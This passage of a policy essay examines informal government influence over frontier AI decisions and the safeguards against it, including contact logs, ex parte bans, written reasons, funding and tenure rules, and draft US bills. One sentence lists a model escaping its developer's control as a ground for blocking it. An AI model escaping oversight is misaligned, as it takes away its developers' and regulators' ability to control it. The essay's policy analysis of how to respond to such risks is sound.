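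The third position starts from the fact that informal control already exists. Frazier and Rozenshtein expected private deals to continue if Trump dropped his executive order, and they quoted Dean Ball's description of that alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless". On 26 May, 17 days before the order against Fable 5, they also predicted that a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach.

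That prediction looks successful, although the president had signed a voluntary review process ten days before the order and it did not prevent the shutdown. The details of the process were still unfinished, so the shutdown was not a full test of it. Frazier and Rozenshtein were defending a voluntary process rather than a licensing body, and thought lasting stability would have to come from Congress.

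Their argument shows why doing nothing leaves informal control in place, but it doesn't show that a formal body would end that control. The FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FCC all have formal powers, and outsiders have influenced them anyway. If Congress created an AI body and left the export controls, the supply chain label and government contracts as they are, the White House could pressure the new body and still use those tools to bypass it.

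A draft bill written by Anthropic tries to deal with this by letting the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable 5, which other models could also exploit, June's order would probably have failed the bill's test for blocking a model.

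## Rules that limit informal influence, and what they cost

Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before halting a model. This would protect developers from rushed or spiteful orders, but no judge would hear about a phone call that persuaded officials to leave a dangerous model alone. Other safeguards cover other routes of informal influence, but people have found ways around most of them.

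### Contact logs and the San Onofre meeting

A contact log makes private bargaining visible. Anyone who talks to a decision-maker about a pending case must file a note of who spoke, when and about what, so that rivals can reply. Under the FCC's revised rules on private contacts (FCC, 1997), people may lobby the agency privately about most general rules if they file a summary, but not about many disputes between particular parties.

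Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying at OIRA only because the office logs its meetings. But a log doesn't cover contacts that take place before logging begins, such as during OIRA's informal reviews, or meetings held elsewhere. In 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials were meeting lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop, so those meetings didn't appear in the White House visitor log.

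People can also ignore the rule. On 26 March 2013 Michael Peevey, the president of California's Public Utilities Commission, met Stephen Pickett, an executive at the power company Southern California Edison, in a Warsaw hotel. Edison's San Onofre nuclear plant had leaked radiation the year before, and the commission would have to decide who paid if the plant never reopened. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), Pickett's notes indicated that the two men discussed how a settlement might divide the costs.

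California allowed such conversations in rate cases, provided the company reported them. Edison filed its notice 686 days after the meeting. KQED reported that the notes became public after state agents raided Peevey's home while investigating something else. Peevey himself had no duty to disclose the meeting, so the rule relied entirely on the company to report it.

By then the commission had unanimously approved a settlement, nearly 20 months after the Warsaw meeting, according to Courthouse News. The plant's owners took on $1.4 billion of the closing costs and their customers took on $3.3 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported.

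In December 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2015) fined Edison $16.7 million. Of that, $190,000 was for eight unreported contacts, or less than $24,000 each. Almost all the rest was for a continuing ethics violation that began when Edison failed to report the Warsaw meeting. The judge had called Pickett's failure "grossly negligent" in the CPUC's *Proposed Decision* (2015).

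The fine was small compared with the money at stake. Moving 1% of the $4.7 billion from the owners to their customers would have saved the owners $47 million. Capitol Weekly noted that Edison's parent company had earned $421 million in a single quarter, so the fine amounted to less than four days' profit.

The notes don't prove that the conversation changed the settlement. The commission reopened the record in May 2016 and later told the parties to discuss changes (CPUC 2016), and in 2018 it approved a new deal that saved customers about $775 million. The log helped only because of an unrelated criminal investigation. A rule requiring commissioners to report contacts as well would have given the public a second chance to learn about Warsaw in time.

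### Bans on private contact and the room left for presidents

A ban on private contact goes further than a log of it. In the 1950s, a businessman who wanted a television channel took every FCC commissioner to lunch and gave them all turkeys two years in a row. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's decision, even though the FCC argued that it was making a general rule, not judging a dispute.

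The same court, the D.C. Circuit, extended the principle in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The FCC had limited which programmes cable and subscription channels could sell to viewers. When the judges asked about private contacts, they received a list more than 60 pages long, with contacts involving almost every party in the case. They worried that the commission had one record for the public and another for insiders.

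*Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977) describes a restriction under which agency officials should not discuss the merits of a proposed rule with interested people outside public proceedings once the proposal has been published. Nathanson's report supported a recommendation by the Administrative Conference, which opposed a general ban on such discussions because it would slow rulemaking and could deprive agencies of useful information.

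The ban didn't last long in this form. Later in 1977 another panel of the court limited it largely to cases where rivals compete for something valuable, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told judges not to invent procedures that Congress hadn't required. Even at its strictest, the ban didn't cover the months before a proposal, the period that Yackee studied.

The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) settled how far such limits apply to the White House. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency set pollution standards for new coal-fired power plants. After the comment period closed, its officials met with industry groups, the Senate majority leader and President Carter. The Clean Air Act required the agency to file summaries of important conversations, but it filed no summary of one meeting with White House officials.

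The court accepted this because, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the judges thought it enough that evidence in the public record must support every rule. They also found no proof that the senator had persuaded the agency to rely on irrelevant considerations. A Cato Institute comment that year welcomed the judgment as a "ringing endorsement" of presidents' efforts to monitor agencies.

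The judges admitted that a president's private pressure could lead an agency to choose a different rule that the record also supported, and that courts couldn't detect this. Such a change is easier to make when the record is large. *Jawboning Administrative Agencies* (1980), a study of private White House contacts, gives the example of a 1978 limit on cotton dust in factories. The record for that rule ran to more than 100,000 pages and could probably have supported several different limits.

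Presidents have less room to intervene when an agency decides an individual case. The court in *Costle* suggested that fairness might require a record of White House conversations about such a case. *Presidential Intervention in Informal Rulemaking* notes that when a statute requires a formal hearing and a decision based on the hearing record, federal law bans interested outsiders from contacting the decision-makers privately. In 1993 another appeals court applied the ban to the president and his staff in a dispute over logging and endangered owls.

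Congress could make private White House calls about an AI licence unlawful by requiring the approval body to base its decision on the record of a hearing. If Congress required only an informal decision, the ban on private contacts in formal proceedings wouldn't apply. A hearing could easily take months, though, and the ban would also stop a security official from privately warning the approval body about a spy unless the statute made an exception.

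### Written reasons and appeals

Requiring officials to give written reasons makes it harder for them to act on considerations they can't defend in public. In 2019 the US Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said it needed the question to enforce voting rights. The Court found this explanation contrived, because the evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards.

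The challengers won with internal emails and testimony obtained through litigation. The published reasons alone looked respectable, and officials elsewhere can write equally respectable ones after a private call has settled the matter. Officials also don't have to give reasons while a file is waiting for a decision. An approval body could address this by publishing the date each stage began and the reason for every pause, though officials could still give vague reasons.

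An appeal lets a court or tribunal test the reasons for a decision, but usually only after the decision has been made. Under English planning law, however, an applicant can treat a local authority's missed deadline as a refusal and appeal. The deadline is eight weeks for most small projects. Someone else then judges the project on its merits, so the authority can't block it by failing to decide, but the project isn't approved automatically either. For a fast-moving AI model, the appeal would have to take days, and a developer that needs officials' goodwill next month may still prefer to negotiate.

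### Tenure, money and later jobs

Fixed terms protect members from an outside office that could otherwise dismiss them. The best evidence on tenure comes from central banks. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors left office was a better guide to inflation. These findings can't prove that independence lowers inflation, since countries that dislike inflation may also leave their central bankers alone.

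A protected term protects a regulator only if the government respects it, as President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner showed. The legal protection has also weakened in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court denied it to a consumer agency run by a single director, and in 2025 it let the president keep dismissed members of two federal boards out of office while they sued. Strong tenure can also keep a bad regulator in office for years.

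Independent funding addresses the same outside pressure. An approval body could collect a levy set by statute instead of asking a ministry for money each year. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget, from developers that together earned $100 billion. The levy should not depend on how many models the body approves or how quickly, because applicants would then gain the influence that ministers lost. A legislature can still change the formula, as Congress did in 2025 when it cut the consumer agency's funding cap by almost half.

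That money could pay for testers and computers, which would reduce the applicant's control over what the agency knows. Boeing could leave the FAA uninformed about a simulator test because Boeing had run the test itself. An agency that runs its own tests of an AI model can find bad results without relying on the developer to report them, but it needs full access to the model and experts whom developers also want to hire.

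Limits on officials' later employment deal with that last problem. US law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government in a specific case they handled, and many senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. They can usually still advise a new employer behind the scenes. A rule that only stopped officials from joining one applicant company would also fail to prevent favours to neighbouring firms, like those in the patent study. A broader ban would prevent more of these favours but make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

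### What voting rules and openness do to a committee

Elections provide good evidence that a secret ballot makes votes harder to control. Until 1958 Chilean landlords could see how their workers voted. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) found that right-wing parties lost support after the ballot became secret, especially where many people worked on large estates.

The public has a claim to know what members of a regulator's board did, which it doesn't have with voters in an election. US law already requires agencies to publish each member's final vote. A compromise is to keep votes public but decide by majority on a fixed date, so that one member can't delay a decision by asking for more time. Members can get around this rule by settling everything informally and voting only as a formality.

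The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires US agencies run by several members to hold most of their meetings in public. A discussion of agency business counts as a meeting if it includes enough members to act for the agency. On a five-member commission, two members can therefore discuss a case privately, but three can't.

*Implementation and Effects of the Federal Government in the Sunshine Act* (Welborn, Lyons and Thomas, 1984), a study for the Administrative Conference, found that after the Act, agency members deliberated less as a group and worked more in isolation, through staff and one-to-one conversations. Thirty years later, *The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century* (Bull, 2014) found agencies still relying on written votes, in which members approve papers without meeting. Both studies draw heavily on what officials said, and officials often dislike open meetings.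 But the pattern is plausible, and it could help lobbyists, who can tell each member something different when members seldom discuss a case together.

Publishing transcripts after a delay has had more mixed effects. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee taped its meetings, but most members didn't know that verbatim transcripts survived. When this came out in 1993, the committee agreed to publish them after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to sort members' remarks from before and after the change by topic. They compared new members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose.

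After the change, newcomers came better prepared. They covered more topics when discussing the economy and cited more data. But when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the chairman's topics. The study weighed these effects by measuring how much colleagues later took up subjects that a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the conformity.

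That evidence is careful, but it covers only one committee, whose members expected historians and investors to read the transcripts. Members of an AI board might instead fear how a future employer would react. Delayed transcripts still look safer than open meetings, because members can test an argument without an audience that day but know that someone may read it later.

### A late warning about a released model

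Suppose a country has a Model Authority with a five-member board, secure funding and its own testers. It has licensed Heron, a model from the developer Pellam, and Heron has been on sale for a week. At 4 pm on a Thursday, the head of Ostrel, a rival developer, telephones a board member and says his researchers can make Heron write working attacks on the software that controls power grids.

The board member doesn't discuss it. She sends him to a duty officer, who asks for the exact prompts and outputs in writing, along with a statement of Ostrel's interests. She and the duty officer both log the call. The same log records everyone else who contacts the authority about Heron, including ministers and the president's staff, whom the law would otherwise leave out. Pellam receives the technical report that evening and can respond to it.

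The testers don't know who complained. They try the technique 50 times each on Heron and three other models already on sale, including Ostrel's. If it works about 40 times on every model, withdrawing Heron alone would protect hardly anyone. If it works 40 times on Heron and no more than three times on any other model, the board has grounds to act.

The board votes by majority at a fixed hour, even if one member wants to wait. It chooses the narrowest restriction that deals with the flaw, such as switching off Heron's coding tools for customers who haven't proved their identity. The order lapses after 14 days unless the board makes a full finding, and the board can't issue another order on the same evidence.

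| Step | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt and logging | 2 hours after the call | Who made contact and about which model, within a week |
| Report sent to Pellam | 6 hours after the call | Nothing yet |
| Technical check | 54 hours after the call | The success rates, once Pellam has fixed the flaw |
| Vote on an order | 60 hours after the call | What the order restricts, its legal basis and when it ends |
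| Appeal hearing | 5 days after the order | The judgment, without the secret parts |

The need for secrecy can justify withholding the prompts, the attack code and anything that would expose an intelligence source, all of which a judge with security clearance can read. Secrecy can't justify hiding that an order exists, who asked for it or what Pellam must do to end it, because those facts would be of little help to an attacker. If the board decides not to act, it should also publish its reasons, since Pellam's friends may have lobbied privately too.

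This procedure takes until early Sunday, whereas the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how likely the flaw is to be real and how much harm it would do. Suppose Heron brings its users $10 million of benefits a day and there is a 5% chance that the flaw is real. Switching the model off during the two and a half days of checking would cost users $25 million. Leaving it on is cheaper on average unless a real flaw would do more than $200 million of harm a day. If the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to $20 million.

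If an attack is already in progress, the authority's chair should be able to issue a 72-hour order before the tests finish. She would have to state in writing why the order couldn't wait for the tests, and it would expire unless the board confirmed it.

Government officials can most easily avoid these rules by asking Pellam to withdraw Heron voluntarily. The statute should therefore treat any such request as an order, which officials must write down and the board must confirm within 72 hours. Pellam might still obey an unrecorded call if it feared losing a defence contract, but the rule would at least give it a legal reason to cite if it refused.

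### Proposals for a statutory process

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, focuses on who judges a model under the existing voluntary review. It objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Department of Defense appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

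Published criteria would make favours easier to spot, because a rejected bank could compare itself with an accepted one. The research centres would also bring expertise that the model's developer doesn't pay for. But several of them depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI models. The proposal therefore protects the tests from developers' influence better than from the government's.

OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), in June it wanted federal evaluations of the most capable models before release but opposed letting regulators decide whether developers could deploy them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* would give the testing to a stronger CAISI. By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs was calling for mandatory national rules and shared standards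 for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane didn't specify who would order a developer to stop.

That omission probably encourages informal influence, because officials who have an alarming test result but no lawful way to act on it are likely to phone the developer instead, as the White House did with GPT-5.6.

Anthropic accepts a power to block if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill would require outside evaluators to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find an imminent danger. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

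Requiring a judge's order first would force officials to bring evidence, and it needn't be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. The company would benefit from its own proposal, which Baker Botts notes would override some state laws on safety disclosure and incident reporting.

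The competing bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in Anthropic's draft. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then prove that adequate evidence supports the order, and must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

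These limits on a formal order are strong, but they leave gaps. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issued a final order. Forty-five days is also nearly as long as the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. Provisional orders go to Congress within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish them. An order as short as June's 18-day controls could therefore lapse before a judge or the public examined it.

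The bill's emergency section also doesn't require a log of who asked for an order. The new under secretary who would license the outside evaluators owes the job to the Commerce Secretary. If the White House gave a different reason for acting, such as access by foreigners, it could argue that the exclusive procedure didn't apply. A developer could sue over an unlawful restriction, but it might prefer to comply, as OpenAI did in June.

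The Senate negotiators' draft would add a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

The Cato Institute also wants Congress to act, but only on significant risks. Under a narrow statute, officials would make fewer decisions that anyone could influence. But officials worried about a risk outside the statute could use only the informal methods that Cato objects to, unless Congress restricted those too.
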